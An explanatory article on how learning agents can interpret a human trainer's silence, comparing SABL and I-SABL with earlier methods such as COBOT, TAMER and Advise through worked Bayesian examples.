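# Trainers' feedback strategies and the meaning of silence in learning from human feedback

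## Reward, punishment and no response: the background

In learning from human feedback, a person called the trainer teaches an artificial agent, such as a robot or a character on a screen, by watching what it does and responding. After each action, the trainer can reward the agent, punish it, or do nothing. Rewards and punishments are explicit feedback. Doing nothing, or silence, is harder for an agent to use, because it is common and its meaning varies from one trainer to the next.

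The meaning of a trainer's silence depends on when the trainer usually gives feedback. A dog whose trainer hands out a treat for every good response can infer from a missing treat that it got something wrong. An employee whose supervisor speaks up only when there is a problem can take silence to mean that the work is fine. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) start from the dog trainer example and observe that silence means the opposite when a trainer only ever punishes.

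Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms around this observation. Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) requires advance information about when the trainer tends to respond and when she tends to stay silent. Inferring SABL (I-SABL) infers this during training. Earlier algorithms either gave silence the same meaning for every trainer or ignored it.

### The setting

In each round of training, the agent observes a situation and takes one action, and the trainer rewards the action, punishes it or stays silent. The agent's task is to learn a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field by Najar and Chetouani (2020), defines a policy more generally, as the probability of choosing each action in each situation. The simpler definition is enough for the work on SABL, where each situation has one correct action.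 The trainer has a target policy in mind, written λ*, which the agent never observes and has to infer from the trainer's responses.

Najar and Chetouani class this kind of teaching as evaluative feedback. The trainer judges an action after it happens, but does not demonstrate the task or name the right action. In a task with four possible actions, a punishment rules out one and leaves three, unless the trainer made a mistake.

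The live trials of SABL used a contextual bandit, a type of task in which the agent sees a situation and picks an action that has no influence on which situation comes next. In the trials, rats arrived from twelve points around the edge of a field, and a virtual dog in the middle ran towards one of the four sides. The dog's choice did not affect where the next rat came from, so the trainer had only the current action to judge. Tetris, by contrast, is a sequential task, because each piece a player puts down changes the board for the next piece. A trainer in a sequential task may also be judging what an action will lead to.

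### Four categories and four strategies

The idea that trainers have different habits comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a voluntary behaviour make it more or less frequent. Behaviourists sort these consequences into four categories. A reward (R) makes the behaviour more frequent, and a punishment (P) makes it less frequent. Either can be "positive" (+), meaning that the trainer adds something, or "negative" (−), meaning that she takes something away. The terms do not mean pleasant and unpleasant. Giving a dog a treat is R+. Slackening a tight leash once the dog walks to heel is R−, because the trainer removes something unpleasant. Scolding the dog is P+, and taking away a prized toy is P−.

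Loftin and colleagues borrow these labels to describe four feedback strategies, which differ in whether the trainer usually responds or stays silent after correct actions and after incorrect ones.

| Feedback strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Operant label | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | usually reward | usually punishment | R+/P+ | little either way |
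| Reward-focused | usually reward | usually silence | R+/P− | the action was incorrect |
| Punishment-focused | usually silence | usually punishment | R−/P+ | the action was correct |
| Inactive | usually silence | usually silence | R−/P− | little either way |

The labels match the strategies only roughly, as the papers on SABL acknowledge. In Skinner's sense, P− requires the trainer to remove something, as with the toy. A trainer who withholds a treat removes nothing, since the dog never had the treat, but the SABL papers classify both as P−. *Learning Something from Nothing*, a 2014 companion paper by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, goes further and counts doing nothing as either R− or P−, depending on the trainer's strategy. The minus signs in the table therefore stand only for silence, not for removal as they do in psychology.

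Dog trainers have learned that teaching with R+ alone produces fewer unwanted side effects than suppressing bad behaviour with P+. Loftin and colleagues therefore expected many people to focus on reward when training virtual agents too, perhaps without noticing. If they do, an agent that ignores silence misses most of the feedback those trainers give about its mistakes.

### How silence becomes evidence

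To use silence, an agent needs a way to infer from the trainer's lack of response that an action was probably wrong. SABL does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given evidence. For each competing hypothesis, the rule multiplies the prior (how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence came in) by the likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true). It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

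Suppose an agent thinks its action is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, and the trainer then stays silent. If the trainer is reward-focused, and stays silent after 20% of correct actions and 80% of incorrect ones, the agent multiplies each starting probability by the matching rate of silence: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for "correct" and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "incorrect". Rescaled to sum to 1, these give a 20% probability that the action was correct, down from 50%. If the trainer is punishment-focused and the two rates are swapped, silence raises the probability to 80%. If the trainer stays silent equally often after correct and incorrect actions, the probability remains at 50%, however often that is.

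So only the difference between the two rates matters. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) describe the two cases in which silence is informative. In one, the trainer withholds reward to signal failure, and in the other, the trainer withholds punishment to signal that the agent is behaving correctly.

### Silence as a reward of zero

The older approach turns a reward into +1 and a punishment into −1, and the agent looks for the actions that bring the most reward. This is reinforcement learning, except that a person supplies the numbers instead of the usual automatic score. The approach also has to assign a number to silence, and zero is the obvious choice.

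COBOT, an early and unusually public example, was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic or introducing two users to each other. Users could type "reward" or "punish", and the program also counted a hug or a spank as a weaker signal. In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported that over five months the agent took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. Roughly nineteen actions in twenty therefore received no response. According to Loftin and colleagues, COBOT treated each such case as a reward of zero.

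In LambdaMOO, the average reward fell as training went on, but this didn't always mean that learning had failed, as it normally would. The most active trainer, "User M", supplied 594 of the feedback events, and the agent learned to choose a word game User M liked with probability 0.99. User M gave less feedback as the agent got better at pleasing them. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the general decline: users grew bored, and satisfied users saw no need to keep responding. Their data can't fully separate the two, but User M's record fits the second, under which a zero for no response meant approval.

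Loftin and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that a feedback value of zero, which looks neutral because it is halfway between punishment (−1) and reward (+1), leaves the agent without guidance. Perhaps the agent should keep its action because zero is better than −1, or perhaps it should try another because zero is worse than +1.

A simple learner's success can depend heavily on the number assigned to silence. One such learner averages what each action has earned in a given situation, starts every untried action at zero, and always picks the action with the highest average. If silence counts as +0.1, the learner does well with a consistent punishment-focused trainer, because wrong actions earn −1 and the correct one earns +0.1. With a consistent reward-focused trainer, it repeats the first wrong action forever, because that action also earns +0.1, more than the zero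 assigned to untried actions. If silence counts as −0.1, the learner moves on from its mistakes under the reward-focused trainer, but under the punishment-focused trainer it abandons the correct action as soon as it finds it and returns only after trying all the alternatives. If silence counts as exactly zero, an action that met with silence ties with untried actions, and the outcome depends on the programmer's tie-breaking rule.

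The scale is also a problem for explicit feedback. Loftin and colleagues ask whether "good" should be worth +3 or +17 if a trainer can say either "ok" or "good". The trainer's behaviour doesn't determine which value is right.

### Silence as no data

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) ignores silence. The agent learns to predict how strongly the trainer would reward each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In the first version, described in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a human signal of zero does not count as feedback, and the program treats the action as an unlabeled example. Knox and Stone (2009) keep this rule in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, where the algorithm skips the update when the signal is zero. They reason that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because she is satisfied.

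Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Most stopped giving feedback after the fifth game, saying they did not think the agent could get any better. If the program had scored their later silence as zero, the agent would have gradually lost what they had taught it.

However, skipping the update can limit TAMER's exploration. Knox and Stone found that an agent could simply take the action with the highest predicted reward and still try enough alternatives, because a good trainer punishes an undesired action until its predicted reward drops below that of another. A reward-focused trainer instead stays silent after the mistake. The prediction then stays the same, so nothing leads the agent to act differently the next time it meets that situation, unless the trainer's feedback elsewhere happens to change the model.

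### Silence as uninformative about the policy

*Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, comes closest to SABL. They object to turning "that's right" into a reward because someone has to pick the size of the reward by hand. When they ran a conventional reward-based learner for comparison, they set the value of a "right" to 100 in Pac-Man but had to use 1 in Frogger, where larger values could trap the agent in endless loops. Their algorithm, Advise, instead treats each "right" or "wrong" as a direct statement about whether the action was the best one available.

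Advise needs one number about the trainer, her consistency C, which is the probability that a label she gives is accurate. For each action in each situation it keeps a count Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal is then

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

The formula is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. If the action is optimal, each "right" has likelihood C and each "wrong" has likelihood 1 − C. If it is not optimal, these likelihoods are swapped. Each "right" cancels a "wrong", so the probability depends only on Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels. With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" give Δ = 2 and a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

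If the trainer then watches the same action twenty more times and says nothing, she adds no labels, so Δ is still 2 and the probability is still 94%. An action that has only ever met with silence has Δ = 0, so its probability stays at 50%. Griffith and colleagues also give a version for situations with a single optimal action, where labels on the other actions count too, but silence has no effect there either. Advise can still learn from these silent moments through the game's score, which it combines with the trainer's labels, but it learns nothing from them about what the trainer wants.

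The reason is that Griffith and colleagues assume the trainer responds to good and bad actions with the same likelihood, L. Silence then has probability 1 − L whether or not the action was optimal, so Bayes' rule multiplies both hypotheses by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling. Ignoring silence is correct for a trainer who responds at random, but not for the dog trainer with her treats, whose chance of responding depends on what the dog did. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, the 2014 paper that introduced SABL and I-SABL, treats feedback as communication that depends on the trainer's strategy as well as on the behaviour she is teaching. The model behind both algorithms replaces the single response rate with two, one for actions the trainer judges correct and one for actions she judges incorrect.

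## A probability model of when a trainer stays silent

Loftin and colleagues treat each response as the outcome of two steps. The trainer first judges whether the action matches her target policy λ* for the current situation, and gets this wrong with probability ε, the error rate. Then, if she thinks the action was correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it.

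The two μ values make up a trainer's feedback strategy. A trainer with both at 0.1 is balanced and responds to nearly everything, while one with both at 0.9 is inactive. The pair (0.1, 0.9), with μ+ first, describes a strongly reward-focused trainer, and (0.9, 0.1) a strongly punishment-focused one. The plus and minus in μ+ and μ− only mark which judgement the trainer made, unlike the signs in R+ and P−.

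### From judgement to response

The agent can see what the trainer does but not what she thinks. It therefore needs the probability of each response given that the action was actually correct or incorrect, which is found by adding the probabilities of the different ways the response can come about. For example, silence after a correct action can come about in two ways. The trainer may recognise the action as correct and withhold her reward, with probability (1 − ε)μ+, or she may mistake it for an error and withhold her punishment, with probability εμ−. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas to a reward-focused trainer (0.1, 0.9) with ε = 0.05.

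| Response | Action correct | Action incorrect | Example, correct | Example, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− | 0.140 | 0.860 |

In Loftin and colleagues' model, a trainer punishes a correct action only when she misjudges it as incorrect. Griffith and colleagues instead assume that the trainer knows the right answer, but that noise between her and the agent sometimes turns a "right" into a "wrong". In Loftin and colleagues' model, the error occurs before the trainer decides whether to respond. A reward-focused trainer who misjudges a correct action will therefore usually do nothing, which is why ε appears in the formulas for silence.

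### What each response is worth as evidence

How strongly a response should change the agent's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the response after a correct action divided by its probability after an incorrect one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the action was correct by this ratio. For a reward, the factor (1 − μ+) cancels, which leaves (1 − ε)/ε. For a punishment, (1 − μ−) cancels and leaves ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, a reward multiplies the odds by 19 and a punishment divides them by 19, whatever the trainer's strategy, so a reward counts as much from a trainer who rarely gives one as from a trainer who often does.

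Nothing cancels so neatly for silence. Its likelihood ratio is

[(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−] / [εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−].

Subtracting the ratio's denominator from its numerator gives (1 − 2ε)(μ+ − μ−). As long as the trainer judges correctly more than half the time, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the sign depends only on which μ is larger. If μ+ is greater than μ−, the ratio is above 1 and silence is evidence that the action was correct. If μ+ is smaller, the ratio is below 1 and silence is evidence of a mistake. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and the agent learns nothing from silence.

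How far the ratio is from 1 depends on ε and on the proportion between the two μ values. Dividing both μ values by five doesn't change the ratio, so silence from a trainer with μ values of 0.02 and 0.18 is as informative as silence from one with 0.1 and 0.9. The trainer with the lower values is silent much less often. She would count as balanced in the scheme of Loftin and colleagues, because she responds to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. They point out that a balanced trainer can still lean to one side, and that an agent could gain something from her silences.

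Silence can never be stronger evidence than an explicit response, but it is equally strong when one μ is zero and the other is not. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* illustrates a reward-focused strategy with such a case, μ+ = 0 and μ− = 1. This trainer is silent only when she thinks the action was incorrect, so her silence has the same likelihood ratio as a punishment.

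### SABL step by step

SABL keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry is the probability that the action is the correct one in that situation. In the rat-chasing task, with twelve arrival points and four directions, the table has 48 entries. The programmer sets ε, μ+ and μ− before training starts, and the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Give all the actions in a row the same probability, which is 0.25 if there are four.
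2. Observe the situation and take the action with the highest probability in its row.
3. Wait until the round ends, then read the trainer's last signal, or record silence if she gave none.
4. For each action in the row, suppose that it is the correct one. Multiply its probability by the probability that the trainer would have responded as she did.
5. Rescale the row so that it adds up to 1, and go back to step 2 until the trainer ends the session.

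Step 4 gives the agent's action the probability for a correct action and all the others the probability for an incorrect action, because if one of the others is right, the agent's choice was wrong. Only one row changes per round, so what the dog learns about a rat from the top left doesn't affect its response to a rat from the top right. Loftin and colleagues gave their algorithms no information about the layout of the field.

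They describe the result as a maximum likelihood estimate of λ*, meaning the policy that makes the whole history of feedback most probable. Because every action starts with the same probability, this is also the policy with the highest probability in the table. The agent doesn't need to store the history, since each row sums up the evidence for its situation.

Now suppose that a rat appears, the dog runs up, and the trainer stays silent. All four directions stood at 0.25, and ε is 0.05. If the programmer has set SABL for a reward-focused trainer, the entry for "up" becomes 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035, and each of the other three becomes 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.215. Together they add up to 0.68. Dividing by this total gives about 0.05 for "up" and 0.32 for each of the others. The same silence leads to quite different results under the other settings:

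| Assumed strategy (μ+, μ−) | Silence if "up" is correct | Silence if "up" is incorrect | Likelihood ratio | New probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6.14 | 0.67 |
| Inactive (0.9, 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.25 |

When a rat next comes from the same point, the agent with the reward-focused setting will try another direction, and the agent with the punishment-focused setting will choose "up" again. Under the balanced and inactive settings, all four directions are still tied, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. An explicit response would have had the same effect under all four settings: a reward would have raised "up" to 0.86, and a punishment would have lowered it to 0.02.

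### Adding up the evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes responses easier to compare over many rounds. With ε = 0.05, a reward adds ln 19, or about 2.94, to the log odds that the action was correct, and a punishment subtracts the same amount. Silence from a strongly punishment-focused trainer adds about 1.82, and silence from a strongly reward-focused one subtracts about 1.82. Five such silences from the same trainer therefore shift the log odds slightly more than three explicit responses of the same kind.

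These weights depend on ε. Loftin and colleagues estimated an average ε of 0.085 in their two studies with volunteers, which gives a reward a weight of about 2.4. Their estimate for a study with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk was 0.034, which gives a weight of about 3.3. When the trainer is less accurate, every response counts for less, but silence loses a smaller share of its weight than a reward does. At ε = 0.2, which they used in simulations, a reward has a weight of 1.39 and a one-sided silence 1.05.

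The estimates of ε come from explicit feedback alone, because a silent trainer gives no sign of what she thought. However, the share of her signals that are wrong can be a misleading estimate of ε. If the reward-focused trainer in the example watches an agent that is right nine times in ten, only about 1% of her signals will be wrong, although she misjudges 5% of its actions. Most of her mistakes happen when she takes a correct action to be wrong, and she usually stays silent when she thinks an action is wrong.

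If the two μ values are equal, SABL reduces to an earlier method by Griffith and colleagues. For a situation with a single optimal action, their method scores each action a as C^Δa multiplied by (1 − C) to the power of the summed Δ values of all the other actions, where C is again the trainer's consistency and Δ is an action's net number of "right" labels. Each "right" label for a therefore multiplies its odds against any other action by C/(1 − C). With C = 1 − ε, SABL multiplies the odds by the same factor after a reward. SABL adds a term for silence to the earlier formula.

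### Labels and numbers

Loftin and colleagues treat feedback as discrete communication, in which the trainer sends one of a few messages about whether the action was right. A weight of +2.94 therefore measures how strongly the feedback suggests that the action is correct, whereas a numerical reward of +1 would measure how good the action is. Repeated rewards from the trainer make the agent more certain that an action is correct without implying that the action is any better.

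*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes three ways to interpret a trainer's feedback. TAMER treats it as the value of an action. The later COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats it as the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent currently tends to do. Policy shaping (Griffith and colleagues) treats it as a label for whether the action is optimal, as does SABL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) also lists learning from categorical feedback as a separate type.

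The difference matters even if the programmer designs a numeric learner for the trainer's strategy. Suppose the trainer is punishment-focused, so the programmer counts silence as +0.1. The agent finds the correct action and gets a reward, so the action's average is 1. The trainer is satisfied and says nothing for the next nine rounds, and the average falls to 0.19. Two mistaken punishments then push it below zero, and the agent moves on to an untried action. Loftin and colleagues warn that silent approval can lower the estimate of a correct action in this way, until the agent may choose a different one. In SABL, with the matching strategy, each of the nine silences raises the probability that the action is correct, and after both punishments it would still be above 99.9%. A higher value for silence would protect the numeric learner better, but the programmer would have to guess it.

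However, a learner that treats feedback as numbers can represent preferences that SABL can't. If "up" is the best action and "left" is acceptable, a numeric learner can store 1 for "up" and 0.5 for "left". In SABL, a reward for "left" is evidence against "up", because the model assumes that only one action is correct. After three rewards for "up" and one for "left", SABL gives "up" a probability of 99.7% and "left" 0.3%. The trainer may have meant that both were fine, but SABL can only treat the reward for "left" as the trainer's mistake.

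A numeric reading also allows for degrees of praise. In what *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls scalar-valued critique, the size of the number represents how good or bad the agent's policy is, though the survey adds that people usually give numbers that are not optimal for this purpose. Loftin and colleagues allow one level of reward and one of punishment, but they suggest that their model could give stronger signals a lower ε, because a trainer is less likely to say "Great!" by mistake than "good". If "good" had an error rate of 10% and "Great!" one of 1%, the first would multiply the odds by 9 and the second by 99. They left this out because they doubted that strength tracks correctness. A stronger response may only mean that the trainer is frustrated, or it may reflect her view of the agent's overall performance.

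The best evidence that people use feedback as a message comes from a psychology paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). Participants taught a virtual dog to reach a house by a garden path without stepping on the flowerbeds. In the first experiment, 39 people saw each possible move separately and responded on a slider that ran from an electric shock, through doing nothing, to a few treats. The experiment tested whether their feedback contained a loop of moves with a net gain, such as praise for stepping forward that outweighed any penalty for stepping back. A dog that maximized reward would circle in such a loop forever and never enter the house, while a dog that took praise to mean "this was the right move" would not get stuck.

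Of the 39 participants, 36 produced at least one such loop. In later experiments, people trained learners that responded to their feedback, and they kept rewarding the intermediate steps even when the learner exploited those rewards. This is strong evidence against the idea that people give rewards for an agent to maximise, but it doesn't apply directly to the rat task. Ho and colleagues point out that a task with only a single action to choose can't distinguish the two readings. In the rat task, no loop can form because the dog's move doesn't affect what comes next, so the evidence for SABL has to come from how fast the agents learn.

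Participants could pick any point on the slider, but 79% of their responses fell very close to one of its five marked positions. This fits the view that feedback comes in categories, but the marks probably drew responses toward them, and five categories are still more than SABL's three.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give a theoretical reason for treating feedback as information. They imagine a student whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. The praise stops after he graduates, but he goes on writing this way. If praise were simply a reward to maximise, he should drop the habit once it ended. He keeps the habit because the praise taught him something about good writing, and the mentor's later silence doesn't erase that. On their account, however, feedback conveys the value of an action, which comes in degrees. Their argument supports Loftin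 and colleagues' view that feedback is communication, but not the idea that it simply labels an action correct or incorrect.

### Where the assumptions strain

The garden experiment shows how the assumption of one correct action per situation can fail. A cluster of 16 participants rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Eleven of them had mentioned the house when describing the goal beforehand, so most had understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later. SABL would treat each reward for a backward step as 19 to 1 evidence that backward was the one correct move. Later models allow for degrees of correctness.

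Timing is a more practical problem. A new rat arrived every two seconds, and one participant complained that their rewards and punishments were badly timed at first. The model doesn't account for late responses. If a reward-focused trainer rewards a correct action one round late, SABL with the matching setting records silence for that action and subtracts 1.82 instead of adding 2.94. It then credits the reward to the dog's next action, unless the trainer sends another signal before that round ends. Loftin and colleagues suggest averaging feedback over a longer period, as some related work does.

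Only the last signal in a round counts, so trainers who press the wrong key can correct it at once. This rule also ignores repeated signals. When one participant gave up to five rewards for a single success, SABL counted them as one. Five quick presses probably come from a single judgement, so if that judgement is wrong, all five are wrong. Repeated signals would be stronger evidence if each came from a separate judgement, because a trainer is less likely to make the same mistake five times than once.

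SABL's most important assumption about silence is that μ+ and μ− stay constant. Its probabilities depend only on the current situation and action, so a trainer should be as likely to stay silent after a correct action in the hundredth round as in the first. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* notes that human teachers tend to give less feedback as learning goes on, for reasons such as boredom and fatigue. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper that introduced COACH, reports experiments in which people's feedback depended on the agent's current policy. A trainer may therefore praise an action while the agent is struggling but stay silent after the same action once the agent has improved.

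One participant in the rat studies described doing this on purpose, rewarding every correct response at first, switching to occasional rewards as the dog got better, and ignoring mistakes throughout. Suppose such a trainer starts at (0.1, 0.9) and ends at (0.6, 0.9). Silence after a correct action is now common, so each silence should lower the log odds by only about 0.36, but SABL, still set to (0.1, 0.9), subtracts 1.82. At this point the remaining rewards roughly balance the silences, and the agent's confidence in a correct action stops growing. If the trainer rewards even less often, that confidence falls on average with each round, and the agent may eventually abandon a behaviour that the trainer stopped rewarding because the agent had already learned it.

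## Inferring an unknown trainer's strategy

SABL needs values for μ+ and μ− before training starts, but a programmer who builds an agent for the public can't know who will train it. A wrong guess can do more harm than ignoring silence. If the programmer sets SABL for a punishment-focused trainer but the actual trainer is reward-focused, the agent treats each silence after a mistake as approval. I-SABL avoids the guess by estimating the strategy from the trainer's responses.

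### Starting from the clear cases

The agent needs to know the trainer's strategy to interpret her silence, but it needs to know which actions were correct to infer the strategy. It can start with explicit feedback, because a reward or a punishment is equally strong evidence about an action under every strategy. A few rewards or punishments can show the agent the correct action in some situations before it knows the strategy. The agent can then check when the trainer stayed silent in those situations. If she was mostly silent after wrong actions, she is probably reward-focused, and her silence in a less familiar situation probably means a mistake too.

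Suppose the agent considers three candidate strategies, equally probable at the start, with ε = 0.05. In one situation, it has gone left three times and received a reward each time, and it has gone right twice and received no feedback. The three rewards multiply the odds of "left" against any other action by 19³, or 6,859, so the agent can safely treat "left" as correct. It then calculates how probable the three rewards and two silences would be under each strategy.

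| Candidate strategy (μ+, μ−) | One reward after "left" | One silence after "right" | All five responses | Share of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.1, 0.1) | 0.855 | 0.10 | 0.00625 | 1.3% |
| Reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) | 0.855 | 0.86 | 0.46227 | 98.7% |
| Punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1) | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.00002 | under 0.01% |

The agent now meets a new situation with four possible actions. It goes up, and the trainer stays silent. Weighted by these shares, the average probability of silence across the three strategies is about 0.139 if "up" is correct and 0.850 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives 0.25 × 0.139 = 0.035 for "up" and 0.75 × 0.850 = 0.637 for the other three actions together, so the probability of "up" falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. SABL would have reached the same figure if the programmer had set it for a reward-focused trainer.

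The two silences contributed less to this result than one might expect. After the three rewards alone, the punishment-focused strategy is already very unlikely, and the balanced and reward-focused strategies each have a probability of about one half. A silence after "up" would then have cut the probability that "up" is correct to about 0.08. Even an agent that can't tell a balanced trainer from a reward-focused one should therefore take silence as a sign of a mistake.

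### Scoring a policy without knowing the strategy

I-SABL looks for the policy λ that maximises

Σₛ p(h, s | λ* = λ),

where h is the history of situations, actions and responses, and the sum runs over the possible strategies s. To score a policy, one supposes that it is the trainer's target and works out how probable the whole history would be under each strategy. Every strategy has the same prior probability, so the sum amounts to an average. A policy scores well if it makes the history probable under many strategies, or very probable under a few.

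SABL could update each situation separately because its μ values were fixed. With an unknown strategy, what the agent concludes about one rat affects how it interprets silence after another, so the situations are no longer independent. The rat task alone has 4¹² or about 16.8 million possible policies, and the number grows exponentially with the number of situations. Loftin and colleagues therefore use expectation maximization (EM), a general method for problems in which some quantity that would make the rest easy is hidden. Here the hidden quantity is the strategy. EM alternates between estimating it and choosing the best policy given that estimate:

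1. Start with a random policy.
2. Treat this policy as correct and calculate how well each strategy explains the history. These probabilities become the strategies' weights.
3. Choose a new policy, the one with the highest weighted average of the log probability of the history.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

The agent follows the resulting policy for one round. After the trainer responds, the agent adds the round to the history and reruns the procedure from a new random policy. In this version, both μ values can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, rather than being limited to three candidate strategies, so the averages are double integrals over the square of possible values.

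### The update rule

Step 3 breaks down into one small choice per situation, so it doesn't require a search through all the policies. This works because the logarithm of the history's probability is a sum, and each response adds a term only for the situation in which it occurred.

Consider one situation and one candidate action, a. First pretend that every action the agent has tried there was wrong. Under a given strategy, the trainer's responses then have some total log probability, which doesn't depend on a. Now suppose that a is correct after all. Only the responses to a change their probabilities, and they shift the total by the same amounts as in SABL: each reward adds ln[(1 − ε)/ε], each punishment subtracts it, and each silence adds the log of its likelihood ratio. Only the amount for silence depends on the strategy, so it is the only one that the agent has to average. In each situation,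 I-SABL picks the action with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences),

where the counts refer to that action in that situation. Loftin and colleagues define α as ln[(1 − ε)/ε] multiplied by the total weight of all the strategies, and β as the weighted integral of the log likelihood ratio of silence. (Their derivation has μ+ in the punishment term where the model requires μ−, but the slip is harmless, because that part of the term drops out.)

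Dividing β by α cancels the total weight and gives the value of one silence in units of one reward, which is easier to interpret. This ratio always lies between −1 and 1. At −1, a silence counts against an action as much as a punishment does. At 0 it has no effect, and at 1 it counts in the action's favor as much as a reward does.

With the three candidate strategies in the example, β/α is about −0.61 after the five responses. If the agent instead starts with a uniform prior over the whole square, the same responses give about −0.45, because the square includes many strategies that are only mildly reward-focused and five responses are too few to rule them out. With this wider prior, the agent needs three silences instead of two to outweigh one reward.

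### What silence can't settle alone

Suppose that each situation offers only two actions, "left" and "right". One trainer is reward-focused, with μ values of (0.1, 0.9), and wants the agent to go left. Another is punishment-focused, with μ values of (0.9, 0.1), and wants it to go right. At ε = 0.05, both trainers respond to 86% of moves to the left and 14% of moves to the right. An agent that recorded only whether the trainer responded could not tell the two apart, however long they trained it.

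The same holds for any strategy in a two-action task. Reversing the target policy and swapping μ+ with μ− leaves the probability of every silence unchanged. Both combinations are equally likely under a uniform prior, so silence alone can't make one more likely than the other.

I-SABL can distinguish the two trainers because it assumes the meaning of the reward and punishment keys. The first trainer rewards 85.5% of moves to the left, while the second rewards only 0.5% of them, all by mistake, so one reward after "left" favours the first trainer by 171 to 1. If the trainer had mistaken each key for the other, the agent would learn the opposite policy with equal confidence.

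Even without the keys, a task with more than two actions gives the agent some evidence about the trainer's strategy. If only one action in four is correct and the agent moves at random, the reward-focused trainer responds to about a third of its moves and the punishment-focused trainer to about two thirds. Work on feedback of unknown meaning relies on a similar imbalance. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), the agent must learn both what a feedback signal means and how to act. The paper proves that this can succeed under three assumptions: the feedback contains information about a hidden reward, it depends on the situation and action only through that reward, and random actions have a low expected reward. The third assumption lets the agent tell success from failure, because the signal that usually follows random actions is probably the bad one.

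The follow-up, *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022), describes two environments with exactly opposite hidden rewards and calls the problem of choosing between them "symmetry breaking". Its solution requires a baseline policy for each action that takes the action often enough and has an extreme reward, and the designer must know whether that extreme is 0 or 1. I-SABL breaks the symmetry by giving reward and punishment fixed meanings, which requires far less of a person who has just read the instructions for two keys.

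### Early mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong key, especially at the start. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants reported "hitting the wrong buttons" at first. An early error can hurt I-SABL more than it hurts SABL with the right setting.

A reward-focused trainer might accidentally reward the agent for going right in the first situation it meets, then stay silent the next five times it goes right there. SABL with the reward-focused setting would have given up on "right" after two silences, when the probability that it is correct falls to 14%. An agent still weighing the three candidate strategies puts that probability at 41% after all five silences, with about 20% for each of the other actions, and further silences barely change these figures. Two explanations fit this feedback well. Perhaps the trainer is reward-focused and made a mistake, or perhaps she is punishment-focused,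 is pleased with the agent, and happened to say so once. Each new silence has a probability of 0.86 under both explanations, so more silence can't help the agent choose between them, and it keeps going right.

Evidence from other situations resolves this quickly. If the agent also has the earlier history of three rewards for "left" and two silences after "right" in another situation, it becomes almost certain that the trainer is reward-focused, and two silences are again enough to make it abandon the mistaken action. The danger is greatest early on, before the agent has any clear cases to learn from. Loftin and colleagues leave open how the error rate affects I-SABL compared with SABL, since more errors could spoil I-SABL's estimate of the strategy, but knowing the strategy could also help it recover from errors.

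### Local optima and the uniform prior

Each pass of EM leaves the policy's score at least as high as before, but EM can stop at a local optimum, a policy that another pass would not improve even though a better one exists.

The mistaken reward followed by five silences shows how this can happen with I-SABL's continuous range of strategies. If the random starting policy has "right" as the correct action, the silences appear to follow a correct action. The trainer then looks punishment-focused, β is positive, and "right" stays. If the starting policy has any other action as correct, the same silences appear to follow a mistake. β is then negative, the five silences outweigh the reward, and the agent rejects "right". Both outcomes are stable, and which one the agent reaches depends on the random start. In this case "right" scores higher on the objective, so the agent learns what the trainer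 actually wants only by getting stuck at the lower-scoring policy.

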